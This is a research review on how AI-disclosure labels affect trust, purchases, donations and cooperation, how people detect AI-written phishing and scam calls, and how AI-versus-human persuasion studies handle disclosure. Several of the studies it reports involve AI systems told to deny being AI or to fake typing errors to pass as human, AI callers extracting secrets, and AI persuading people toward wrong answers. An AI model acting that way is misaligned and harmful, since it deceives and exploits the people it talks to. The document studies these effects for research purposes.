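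As AI labels become common, people may start to assume that unlabelled messages have a human author. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an "implied truth" effect in research on credibility warnings, where people find items without a warning more believable when other items carry one. If AI labels work in the same way, an unlabelled AI message could seem more credible because other messages are labelled. In Jakesch and colleagues' third study, trust in the "human" profiles rose by about 2 points when the AI profiles had labels, but it rose by as much in the mixture without labels, and neither increase was statistically significant.

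## Do disclosures change what people do as well as what they say they believe?

A label that barely changes people's opinions could still change whether they buy, give or cooperate. Three experiments from before current AI models found such effects, and the largest effect was in telephone sales. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) analysed a field experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive scripted sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot didn't identify itself, customers bought from it as often as from proficient workers and four times as often as from inexperienced ones. The purchase rate fell by more than 79.7% when it said at the start of the call that it was a chatbot.

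Disclosure changes how the chatbot compares with human workers. If inexperienced workers made 10 sales in a given number of calls, proficient workers and the undisclosed chatbot would each make about 40, and the disclosed chatbot about 8. An evaluator could therefore rank the same chatbot level with proficient workers or slightly below inexperienced ones, depending on whether the call began with a disclosure.

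Luo later said that sales can fall by nearly 80% if a customer "realizes it's just a robot" or hears a disclosure, according to Fox School of Business' *Chatbots can help improve sales* (2020). The experiment supports only the claim about disclosure, because it randomized disclosure and not whether customers worked it out for themselves. The drop in sales was also smaller among customers with experience of AI, so it may have shrunk as more people have started using chatbots.

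### Cooperation and donations

In the same year, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues tested how the label affects cooperation in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The partner was either another person or a bot that ran a learning algorithm. The researchers told about half the players the truth about their partner and told the rest the opposite, so the experiment included every combination of actual partner and label.

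Players cooperated in 46% of their decisions with bots and 41% with humans. But they cooperated about ten percentage points less when they thought their partner was a bot, and for most of the game this drop was larger than the bots' advantage. Telling another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot like a human made essentially no difference.

The label had no detectable effect on the opening move. The difference appeared in the second round, even among players whose partners had opened the same way, so the label seems to have changed how people responded to their partner. The bot's algorithm also adapted, lowering its expectations of people who defected and becoming less likely to attempt mutual cooperation with them. Its expectations fell furthest when people knew it was a bot, so part of the ten-point penalty may come from the bot's own changed behaviour.

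In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a chatbot asked 790 online workers to give a children's charity some of the $2 they were earning for the task. Its name appeared beside each message as either "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)". Across all versions of the conversation, 45% of people donated.

However, the label barely changed whether people thought their partner was human: 36.1% of those who saw "Jessie (bot)" did, compared with 34.3% of those who saw "Jessie". Shi and colleagues then restricted the analysis to people whose belief matched the name they saw, and found that the odds of donating were about 40% lower with the "(bot)" label (p < 0.05). This kept about a third of the "Jessie" group and nearly two thirds of the "Jessie (bot)" group, so random assignment no longer made the groups comparable.

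The remaining evidence is close to a correlation between people's guesses and their donations. Like the correlation in Salvi and colleagues' debates, it doesn't show what effect the belief itself has. In the whole sample, people who thought Jessie was human had about 55% higher odds of donating. Some of them said the replies seemed natural or heartfelt, so a conversation that went well could have encouraged people both to think Jessie was human and to donate.

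### Leaving and being persuaded less

Disclosure can reduce sales or donations by making people leave before they hear the message, or by making the message less persuasive to those who stay. The overall rate of buying or donating is the share of people who stay multiplied by the rate among those who stay.

Suppose a bot phones 100 people to ask for a donation. Without disclosure, 80 stay on the line and a quarter of them donate. With disclosure, only 40 stay, but a quarter of them still donate. Now suppose a researcher runs the same test as a survey that pays people only if they finish the conversation.

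| Setting | Stay | Donate | Share of those who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call, no disclosure | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| Phone call, disclosure | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Paid survey, no disclosure | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| Paid survey, disclosure | 100 | 25 | 25% |

Disclosure halves the number of donations on the phone but has no effect in the survey, because pay keeps all the survey participants in the conversation. The survey correctly measures how persuasive the message is to people who hear it, but it doesn't measure any of the donations lost when people hang up.

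The example assumes that the people who leave are as persuadable as those who stay. If the 40 extra people who hung up would never have donated, the disclosed call would still bring in 20 donations, but from 40 listeners instead of 80. The share of listeners who donate would rise from 25% to 50%, even though the call persuaded no one new. Evaluators can avoid mistaking this for greater persuasion by counting actions per person contacted.

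Something similar may have happened with Chinese truck drivers. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to different versions of a call from a freight platform's chatbot, which asked whether they could take a load. The experiment took place in 2022 or earlier and used a scripted bot. Drivers were more likely to hang up when the bot introduced itself as an AI, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*.

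Xu and colleagues report in their online appendix that disclosure lowered the response rate by 11.1 percentage points but had no significant effect on call length or on drivers' interest in accepting an order. Interest rose by an estimated 0.8 points (95% interval −2.4 to 4.0).

In the model, a typical driver who got the plain call had roughly an 85% chance of responding and a 35% chance of showing interest. If the drivers who didn't respond because of the disclosure had been as interested as other drivers, interest should have fallen by about 4.6 points, which is outside the interval. Most of them would therefore probably have turned the load down anyway. This conclusion holds only if Xu and colleagues counted drivers who hung up as not interested, which they appear to have done because the sample size is the same for every outcome.

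Xu and colleagues also made the bot sound more human by adding "uh", "so, um" and similar sounds. The business school describes the benefit as similar with or without disclosure, which is true of interest in an order but not of the response rate. Compared with the plain call, interest rose by 15.0 points with disclosure and 13.3 without it, while the response rate rose by only 1.8 points with disclosure and 7.3 without it. Human-sounding speech therefore halved the drop in response rate caused by disclosure, from 11.1 points to about 5.5.

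The sales calls seem to have failed differently. Luo and colleagues report that their result holds after accounting for hang-ups, so hang-ups probably don't explain all of it. They found that customers were curt with the disclosed chatbot and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. But its calls were also much shorter, so some customers may have heard little of the offer even though they didn't hang up. Disclosing later in the call reduced the penalty, perhaps because customers had already heard the offer or formed a good opinion of the caller.

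The drivers had more reason to listen than the customers did. A driver with an empty truck may want the load no matter who offers it, while someone who gets an unexpected sales call may welcome an excuse to hang up.

### How paid studies hide the people who leave

Shi and colleagues' participants could leave only after ten turns, unless the chatbot ended the conversation first. The researchers also excluded careless participants, including people who typed fewer than 50 words. If people are curt with a bot, as Luo's customers were, this rule could exclude the people whom the label put off.

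Recent studies have the same limitation. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners above a chatbot that tended to agree with its users. One banner said only that the chatbot was an AI, while another warned that it might agree with people even when they were wrong. The researchers recruited 2,800 people to allow for dropouts and failed attention checks, and analysed 2,610. Leaving out dropouts is sensible when studying how a label affects people who use a chatbot, but a study of whether the label stops people from using it would need to count them.

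In Boissin and colleagues' experiment, slightly more participants quit when paired with a supposed expert than with a declared AI. But people who quit a paid study lose their payment, while people who hang up on a caller lose nothing, so survey dropout rates are a poor guide to how many people would ignore a disclosed AI in ordinary life.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

Even among people who stay, a label that has a small effect on opinions may have a larger effect on behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, which meant entering their name and email address on a separate website. In two experiments with 14,779 people, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points,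 compared with an AI conversation about a neutral topic.

The versions of the conversation that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. With so few data points, correlations of about 0.5 would still fit both results. The ranking of the strategies is more informative. Telling the AI to supply facts about the issue changed attitudes most but raised signatures least, by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a mixture of all the strategies.

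The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. Existing supporters don't need to trust an AI's facts to sign, so a label that makes the facts seem less reliable may not affect them much, but they do need to be willing to talk to the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people to engage may be the main obstacle to using AI this way, and they warn that their own participants were paid for their attention. Their experiments compared conversations rather than labels, so they did not test whether disclosure reduces signing.

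### Do the early penalties persist?

Newer studies of disclosure that record behaviour give mixed results. The largest recent drop in support after disclosure comes from Kickstarter, a website where people fund creative projects. In August 2023, it began requiring creators to disclose their use of AI. *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) compares the change in funding for AI projects with the change for other projects over the same period. It estimates that the rule reduced the money raised by AI projects by 39.8% and the number of backers by 23.9%. If both averages describe the same typical project, the remaining backers also gave about 21% less each.

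Kickstarter introduced the rule for everyone at once, so this is not a randomised experiment. If backers were turning against AI for other reasons at the time, the estimate includes that change. Wang and Liang identified AI projects by searching for keywords, so the rule may have added projects to their sample whose creators would otherwise not have mentioned AI. The disclosure also concerned AI's part in making the product, and someone who wants a hand-drawn game has a reason to avoid AI art that doesn't apply to an AI-written argument or appeal.

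Advertising provides a counter-example. *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* combines a field experiment on social media with a survey experiment, and reports that consumers responded more favourably when they knew ChatGPT had helped to write an advertisement. Social media users can scroll past an advertisement, so the field experiment does not depend on participants who are paid to read it. But reading an advertisement takes less effort than a phone call and involves no conversation with the AI.

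In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), people saw charity advertisements written by humans, by an AI or by both, and then chose how much to donate. The actual author made no difference to donations. In one subsample, people who believed an AI had written the advertisement gave 22% less than those who believed a human had. But the researchers did not assign that belief at random, and the advertisements did little to raise donations, so there was little persuasive effect for a belief in AI authorship to weaken. Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with professional canvassers also recorded real donations, but it varied the source, not how the source was labelled.

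Some evidence suggests that labels still affect cooperation. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people play the prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4 Turbo, which they presented as a human, a rule-based program or a large language model. The stated identity affected most of their measures of cooperation. However, they tested only 30 people, and each person played against all three supposed opponents, which probably drew attention to the difference. Communication usually helps people cooperate with each other, but according to *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), its effect between people and AI in games of this kind is almost entirely untested.

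The closest recent evidence on purchases is Salvi and colleagues' shopping experiment, in which a warning and "Sponsored" labels had at most a moderate effect on which books people chose. That experiment disclosed a commercial aim to people who already knew they were using a chatbot. The evidence on whether people follow advice is older. Wang and Liang report that in a study by Tong and colleagues (2021), employees who found out that an AI had produced their performance feedback trusted it less, learned less and did their jobs less well.

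The evidence is thinnest for unsolicited conversations with current AI models. None of these recent studies repeats Luo and colleagues' test with such a model, in which it would call people who are free to hang up, disclose that it is an AI to a random subset of them, and record what they buy or give. It is therefore unclear whether disclosure would cause anything like the 80% loss today.

In *Justification for AI Use*, Grabe and Lübke (2025) registered a trial that comes close to testing this. They planned for an AI phone agent to call 8,000 customers of a large technology company to arrange appointments. Half would hear an extra sentence explaining why an AI was calling, for example that it could offer an earlier appointment. The main outcome is whether the customer books. The researchers also planned to record how many unsuccessful calls end within a minute, which would help to distinguish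 customers who hang up from those who listen and then decline.

But the plan may not isolate the effect of disclosure. In the standard version, the agent gives its name and the purpose of the call. If that introduction doesn't mention AI, the extra sentence in the other version both discloses the AI and justifies its use. The company would also use the same version for everyone it calls on a given day. Over less than four weeks of calls, a few unusually good or bad days could look like an effect of the wording, even with 8,000 customers.

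## Does knowing or suspecting AI authorship protect people from phishing and scams?

Phishing means deceiving people into clicking a harmful link, revealing a password or handing over money, usually by email, text message or phone. Criminals have every reason not to label AI-written messages, even though businesses may have to. Recipients can therefore learn that an AI is behind a scam only by working it out or by hearing it from someone else, such as their employer. Even then, they still need to recognise the fraud itself, because a scam written by a person does as much harm as one written by an AI, and a genuine email from a bank is safe to answer even if an AI drafted it.

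Knowing that an AI wrote an email is weak evidence of fraud if AI also writes many genuine emails. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 emails are phishing, and that an AI wrote 80% of the phishing emails and 40% of the genuine ones. A recipient who correctly identified and deleted every AI-written email would avoid 16 phishing emails but lose 392 genuine ones, and would still receive 4 phishing emails written by people. An AI-written email would have a 3.9% chance of being phishing, compared with 2% for emails in general. If an AI wrote the same share of both kinds, knowing who wrote an email would not help the recipient judge whether it was phishing.

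Knowing that a message is AI-generated helps much more when a scam depends on the sender being a particular person. If a caller claims to be someone's daughter and the voice is synthetic, the claim is false. An automated call about a delivery may still be genuine, because real delivery companies also use automated voices.

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned an AI label, or a warning about AI scams, to phishing messages or calls and measured how many people fell for them, so the evidence is indirect. The closest experiment is probably *Digital Lyrebirds*, in which people played an investment game with an AI partner. They trusted the partner more when it spoke in a clone of their own voice, and the researchers found no evidence that disclosing the AI reduced this extra trust. That result doesn't rule out a reduction, and an investment game isn't a scam. *I Hear, Therefore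 I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026) varied labels about the origin of speech recordings, but it asked its 47 listeners to mark the synthetic parts, not to resist a request.

### Better judgement or just more suspicion

A warning can make people flag more phishing either by helping them tell it from genuine mail or by making them more suspicious of all mail. *Signal detection theory* distinguishes these two effects.

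In this theory, each email seems suspicious to the reader to some degree, and the reader flags any email above a certain threshold. Phishing emails seem more suspicious than genuine ones on average, but the two kinds overlap. *Discrimination*, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A reader with a lower criterion flags more emails of both kinds.

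If H is the share of phishing emails that the reader flags and F is the share of genuine emails that the reader flags, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The table uses invented numbers to compare two warnings.

| | Phishing flagged | Genuine mail flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
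| No warning | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Warning that only raises suspicion | 75% | 34% | 1.09 | −0.13 |
| Warning that improves discrimination | 75% | 20% | 1.52 | 0.08 |

Both warnings raise the share of phishing emails that people flag from 60% to 75%, but the first warning doesn't make people better at telling phishing from genuine emails. With that warning, they would flag 3 more phishing emails and 137 more genuine ones in the inbox of 1,000 emails. It may still be worthwhile if checking an email takes a few seconds and one careless click could cost a company millions.

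In a test with *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), a dataset of synthetic company emails, participants were more likely to flag emails that contained more features associated with phishing. According to the published model, each extra feature raised the odds of flagging by about 46% for both phishing and genuine emails. The features still helped people overall because phishing emails contained more of them. If people come to treat an AI-like style as another such feature, it will help them only if phishing emails have that style more often than genuine emails do.

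Mistaken suspicion would harm honest senders. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) describes a study by Liu and colleagues in which people trusted the writer of an email less after learning that AI was involved. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) cites a similar effect documented by NIST, the US standards agency, in which people distrusted even authentic content more when a label marked its origin as falsified or incomplete than when there was no label.

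Warnings can help people tell phishing from genuine emails if they contain information about the particular message. In an experiment by Nguyen, Jensen and colleagues, summarised in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), 438 students used a system that warned them about emails other people had reported. When the warnings were more accurate, the students caught more phishing and wrongly flagged fewer genuine emails. A general reminder that AI can write convincing scams doesn't identify which messages are scams, so it can help people tell the difference only by leading them to check something more useful, such as the sender's address.

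Studies that test only scams can't show whether a warning helps people recognize scams or just makes them more suspicious in general. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) reports in its title that people heed spoken warnings during scam calls. Those warnings were about fraud, not AI, and responses to scam calls can't show whether people would also hang up on a genuine caller after the same warning. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) describes a similar test of AI-generated alerts, in which all three groups watched the same simulated phone scam.

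### Emails and texts with no label

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison of AI and human phishing. The study randomly assigned 101 people, recruited mainly through universities, to receive one of four kinds of email. Of those who received an ordinary spam email, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI wrote and sent on its own, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct.

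As in an actual attack, none of the emails disclosed its real author. Each group had only about 25 people, so the 95% interval for the difference between the experts and the automated AI extends roughly 28 points in either direction. This makes Heiding and colleagues' conclusion that the AI performed "on par" with experts much less certain than the identical percentages suggest. The comparison also mixes authorship with personalisation, because the AI tailored each email to its recipient while the experts wrote one email for their whole group.

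Afterwards, participants explained why they had or hadn't clicked. About 40% of those who got AI emails said the personal details made them trust the message, compared with about 20% of those who got the experts' email. The most common reason for suspicion was the sender. Heiding and colleagues sorted the explanations into ten categories, none of which concerned whether an AI had written the email. People seem to have judged these emails mostly by whether the offer and the sender were plausible, although some comments about style may have reflected a suspicion of AI.

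A much larger field experiment suggests that phishing emails written by AI and by humans are not always equally effective. *AI Goes Phishing*, published by the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, describes tests with about 7,700 people. According to an account by the IT company Fame Systems, they were employees of a German university, and 3.9% clicked on generic phishing emails, 10.0% on emails personalised by an AI and 24.2% on personalised emails that people had written by hand. Personalisation increased clicks compared with generic emails written by either a human or an AI. The people writing by hand spent around seven minutes on their task, which may explain why they did so much better than the AI, unlike Heiding and colleagues' experts, who used one email for everyone.

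If people could recognise AI writing, they might use it as a reason to check a message more carefully. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, tested whether people can recognise it. In their pilot study, 25 people each saw 12 phishing texts written for them, some by GPT-4 and the rest by students working under time pressure. Participants said they would click on 28% of GPT-4's messages and 21% of the students', a difference that could be due to chance. When asked who had written each message, they did no better than guessing. A rule such as "don't trust texts that sound like AI" would have led them to reject human and AI messages about equally often. A computer program could tell the two sets apart, so the messages differed in ways that people missed or misread.

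Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, divided 70 Americans into two groups. One group rated phishing emails that AI had written using people's social media posts, and the other rated real phishing emails from an industry database. Both groups also rated the same set of legitimate emails. Participants rated suspicion from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

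| Group | Phishing emails | Genuine emails | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written phishing | 2.75 | 3.11 | −0.36 |
| Real phishing | 4.44 | 2.83 | +1.61 |

Participants easily distinguished real phishing from genuine mail, but rated AI-written phishing slightly less suspicious than genuine mail. In signal detection terms, they lost discrimination, but their general suspicion hardly changed, since ratings of genuine emails did not differ significantly between the groups. Being more suspicious of all email wouldn't solve this problem, because people would still reject at least as much genuine mail as phishing.

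The result doesn't show that AI writes better phishing than a skilled person would with the same information. Most real phishing is barely personalised, and Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues attribute most of the AI's advantage to the social media details, not to its fluent writing. The raters also weren't the emails' targets, so they couldn't notice a wrong detail or be persuaded by a correct one.

### Week-long chats and phone calls

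A longer exchange gives people more chances to notice that their partner is an AI. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, had 22 people chat by text with two partners for a week. One was a trained member of the university's staff, and the other was an AI instructed to deny being one. The study imitated the trust-building stage of a romance scam, though the conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants and the human with 18%, and participants also trusted the AI more.

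The difference in installations is less certain than it looks because few people installed either app. About 10 installed the one the AI recommended, and about 4 installed the one the human recommended. Every participant had both partners, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many installed both apps. An exact test gives a p-value of 0.03 if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, and 0.18 if none of them did. The human recommended a puzzle game and the AI recommended a productivity tool, so some people may have chosen the AI's app because they found it more useful.

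Some participants suspected the AI, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all of them dropped the suspicion. One said they were reassured when the partner claimed to be typing between work projects. Yet when Gressel and colleagues revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 identified it correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, in which people reinterpret earlier oddities once they know the answer.

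Another explanation, based on signal detection theory, is that participants may have noticed the difference all along but had a high threshold for concluding that a friendly stranger was a machine. When asked which of two partners was the AI, they only had to compare the two, without deciding whether either was suspicious enough to accuse. Choosing correctly 91% of the time corresponds to a d′ of about 1.9, which is good discrimination. If so, a warning that some online acquaintances are AIs could help people considerably, at least against scams that depend on a human relationship. The study can't show which explanation is right, because nobody received such a warning during the week.

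However, recognising an AI caller may not be enough to protect people. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, had 240 people play the secretary of an invented company and take three phone calls from AI callers. Two asked for harmless information. The third tried to get a password, a social security number or the chief executive's direct phone number, and succeeded with 52% of participants.

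After learning that the callers were AIs, 82% of participants said they had realised this immediately or after a few exchanges. If that is true, then since 52% gave away the information, at least 34% did so despite recognising an AI (82% + 52% − 100%). The 82% is probably too high, because people who have just learned the answer tend to think they already knew it. The question also covered all three calls, so some people may have recognised the AI only after giving the information away. But even if only 60% recognised it in time, at least 12% still complied. Participants may have complied more readily because they were playing a role in which the secrets were invented and their job was to be helpful.

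By contrast, compliance fell sharply after warnings about fraud. Figueiredo and colleagues gave four groups of 60 people increasingly explicit instructions, none of which mentioned AI. The shares below for the two middle groups come from the published counts of failed attempts.

| What the instructions added | Gave away the information |
|---|---|
| Nothing except to behave professionally | 77% |
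| Don't share sensitive information with unknown callers | 58% |
| Examples of sensitive information | 38% |
| Attackers had already deceived the company by phone | 33% |

Most of the fall came from telling people what to protect. Telling them about earlier attacks made little further difference, but the groups were too small to rule out an effect of about 20 points. The researchers recruited the groups one after another instead of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

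Some of this protection probably came from general suspicion. In the later groups, some participants also refused to give a harmless caller the company's public financial information. Counting these refusals in each group would show how much of the improvement came from participants getting better at telling scam calls from harmless ones, and how much from their being readier to suspect any call.

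*AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* reports a much larger survey experiment, in which 4,100 American adults heard recordings of scam calls or read transcripts. How persuasive people found the caller was the strongest predictor of whether they would comply, regardless of whether they thought the caller was an AI or a human. This fits the pattern in the role-play, but thinking the caller was an AI could still have made some difference. People may also have rated the caller as more persuasive because they would have complied. Frequent users of AI were no better than other people at recognising an AI voice.

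Many people may be unable to recognise AI voices even when they try. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) asked 22 listeners whether the voices in 16 short scam recordings were human or AI. Only 37.5% of their answers were correct, when guessing would have given 50%. The paper reports a d′ (a measure of how well listeners told the two apart) of about 0, but this accuracy implies a negative value, around −0.6 if listeners mistook AI voices for human at the same rate as human voices for AI. A negative d′ means that the listeners heard a difference but interpreted it the wrong way round.

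The recordings may explain why. The scripts included every "uh" and pause, so the human speakers had to read hesitations aloud, which can easily sound artificial. There were also only two human speakers, and listeners who misjudged one of them would have been wrong about four recordings. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people rely on misleading clues, such as filler words and emotion, than that they generally do worse than chance.

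### How taking part in a study changes suspicion

Participants who know they are in a phishing study wonder whether each email is phishing, which people rarely do in ordinary life. They therefore catch more of it, and the attack looks less effective than it would be in practice. Heiding and colleagues gave this as their reason for not mentioning phishing or click tracking until afterwards. Other researchers told participants more, as the table shows.

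| Study | What participants heard beforehand | What they didn't hear | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | They would get targeted marketing emails | The emails were phishing and their clicks would be tracked | Clicks |
| Gressel and colleagues | The study was about how people form relationships online | One partner was an AI | Trust and installing an app |
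| Figueiredo and colleagues | They would play a secretary and answer calls | The callers were AIs and one had a hidden aim | Giving away invented secrets |
| Francia and colleagues | They would evaluate messages written for them | Whether humans or an AI would write the messages | Ranking and intention to click |
| Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues | They would judge the quality and suspiciousness of emails | The study was about AI-generated phishing | Ratings |

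The phone calls give a rough estimate of how much an announcement matters. The fall from 77% to 33% between the least and most explicit instructions is a shift of about 1.2 standard deviations on the scale used for d′. If announcing a phishing study had shifted all of Heiding and colleagues' participants by that much, the click rate would have fallen from 54% to about 14% for the AI and expert emails, and from 12% to about 1% for the ordinary spam. The gap between the two rates would have shrunk from 42 points to about 13. With 25 people per group, that is the difference between three or four clicks and none or one, and a difference that small could easily occur by chance.

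An announcement can therefore lower attackers' success and hide differences between them. If an evaluator warned everyone, an AI and a human expert might seem about equally effective only because almost nobody fell for either.

Asking people to rate suspicion may have a similar effect. Participants in Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues' study rated genuine emails about 3 out of 5 for suspicion on average, which is high for ordinary mail. The task may have made them wary, but the emails were also old business messages addressed to strangers, with no context to make them seem normal. Participants in the test that *SCRIPTMIND* describes heard in advance that the call "may be either a phone scam attempt or a legitimate notice". The control group heard this too, so the test measured how much the alerts helped people who already had a reason to be suspicious, which a real victim might not have.

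Heiding and colleagues found that AI models, too, detected more phishing when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its intention was, and they did so without wrongly flagging more genuine emails. That would mean the models became better at telling phishing from genuine email, not just more willing to flag emails. But the larger of the two tests included only 18 genuine emails, and a model that flags none of 18 could still have a true error rate of up to about 15% on genuine emails.

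Concealing a study's purpose can also distort its results in the other direction. Heiding and colleagues' participants had signed up through universities to receive targeted emails, and the experts' email offered them university research projects. Some may have clicked because they were expecting such an email, which could be one reason their click rates were so much higher than those in the German field experiment. In Gressel and colleagues' study, participants had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas many real targets would have stopped replying to a stranger.

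Francia and colleagues' method partly avoids the problem. Their participants first ranked the messages from most to least convincing, then marked the point above which they would click. Someone made more suspicious by the study may set that point higher but still rank the messages in the same order. The ranking can therefore show whether an AI's messages are more convincing than a person's even when participants are on their guard, but not how many people would click on a message on an ordinary working day.

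## How have comparisons of AI and human persuaders handled disclosure?

Researchers who compare AI with human persuaders differ in what they tell participants about the persuader. Some tell them nothing, some say it could be an AI, and others say it is one. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AI did better than humans in some studies and worse in others, and that the context of each study explained much of the variation. That context includes what participants believed about who was persuading them.

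### Telling people nothing

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four single-blind experiments with 18,978 conversations in total. They didn't tell the 6,923 people being persuaded whether their partner was an AI or a human, or ask them to guess. In three of the experiments, AI systems and humans argued for the same ten UK policy positions in text chats that typically lasted about 14 minutes. The table gives the humans' effects and the AI's lead in points out of 100.

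| Human persuaders | Preparation | Humans' effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week ahead, and typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | A say in choosing the issues and about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
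| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, partly spent practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead over the coached debaters comes from the one experiment in which they took part, while the other leads pool all three.

Blinding removes the labels from both the AI and the human persuaders, but persuadees can still guess which kind they are talking to. The AI's long, almost instant replies could easily have revealed what it was. Persuadees in these three experiments also averaged about four conversations each, so many probably met both kinds of partner and could compare them. In the romance-scam study by Gressel and colleagues, nearly everyone could identify the AI once they knew that one of their two partners was an AI. Such comparisons can't explain the AI's whole advantage, because Hackenburg and colleagues also found it in people's first sessions.

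Because the question might have affected later conversations, the researchers didn't ask persuadees to guess whether their partner was an AI. They did ask how human-like the partner seemed, but someone can find a partner human-like while being sure it is an AI.

The researchers' reason for not asking persuadees whether their partner was human or AI hardly applies to the fourth experiment, in which each of 2,888 persuadees had a single session. The AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the session, persuadees could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). Asking after the donation couldn't have changed the amount given, and it would have shown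 whether people thought the AI was human when they donated.

### Making the AI slower and briefer

The version of the AI that Hackenburg and colleagues held to roughly the debaters' length and speed came closer to passing as human. The AI models often ignored instructions about length, so the researchers reset the target every day:

new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the average length they wanted, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the data already collected. If they wanted 51 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first 40% of the data, the new target would be (51 − 24) / 0.6, or 45 words. The final average was 55 words, with a delay of 92 seconds.

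Persuadees rated the constrained AI 7.5 points out of 100 more human-like than the unconstrained one, but it was 4.2 points less persuasive and no longer outperformed the coached debaters. If people had resisted the AI mainly because it seemed like a machine, seeming more human should have made it more persuasive.

But the constraint also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Persuadees rated the constrained AI nearly 12 points lower both on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned from it. Their enjoyment and sense of being understood fell by only about half as much. Across 13 groups of AI and human persuaders, the number of claims was closely related to persuasion (R² = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit).

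This supports Hackenburg and colleagues' view that the AI is more persuasive because it supplies more information, but we can learn little about disclosure from the constrained AI. Suppose that 7.5 more people in every 100 took it for a human, and that this belief made it 5.88 points more persuasive, the gap between the labels in Ballot and colleagues' experiment. The average gain would be only 0.4 points, which a 4-point loss from supplying less information would easily hide. People may also recognize the unconstrained AI as an AI by how many claims it makes. If so, an evaluator can't disguise it without removing much of what makes it persuasive.

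### Telling people that the partner might be an AI

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025; also cited as Schoenegger and colleagues), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, told quiz takers that their partner could be "another human participant or an AI". About 700 Americans answered ten two-choice questions while chatting with either an online worker or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers secretly told the persuader to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. The most persuasive workers and the most accurate quiz takers won £10 bonuses.

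Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer a human argued for 59.9% of the time. Whether the persuader argued for the right or wrong answer was random, so someone who ignored the persuader would still choose the persuader's answer on about half the questions. Relative to that 50% baseline, Claude moved people by about 17.5 percentage points and the humans by 9.9. Claude's lead was larger when it argued for wrong answers (10.3 points) than for right ones (3.5 points).

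Claude's advantage evidently didn't depend on passing as human. The researchers had told it to write casually and make occasional typing errors, but when they asked at the end, about 91% of the people who had talked to Claude thought their partner was an AI, as did about 51% of those who had talked to a human. The blinding index is between 0.82 and 0.91 for the Claude group, depending on how many of the rest were unsure, and no higher than −0.02 for the human group.

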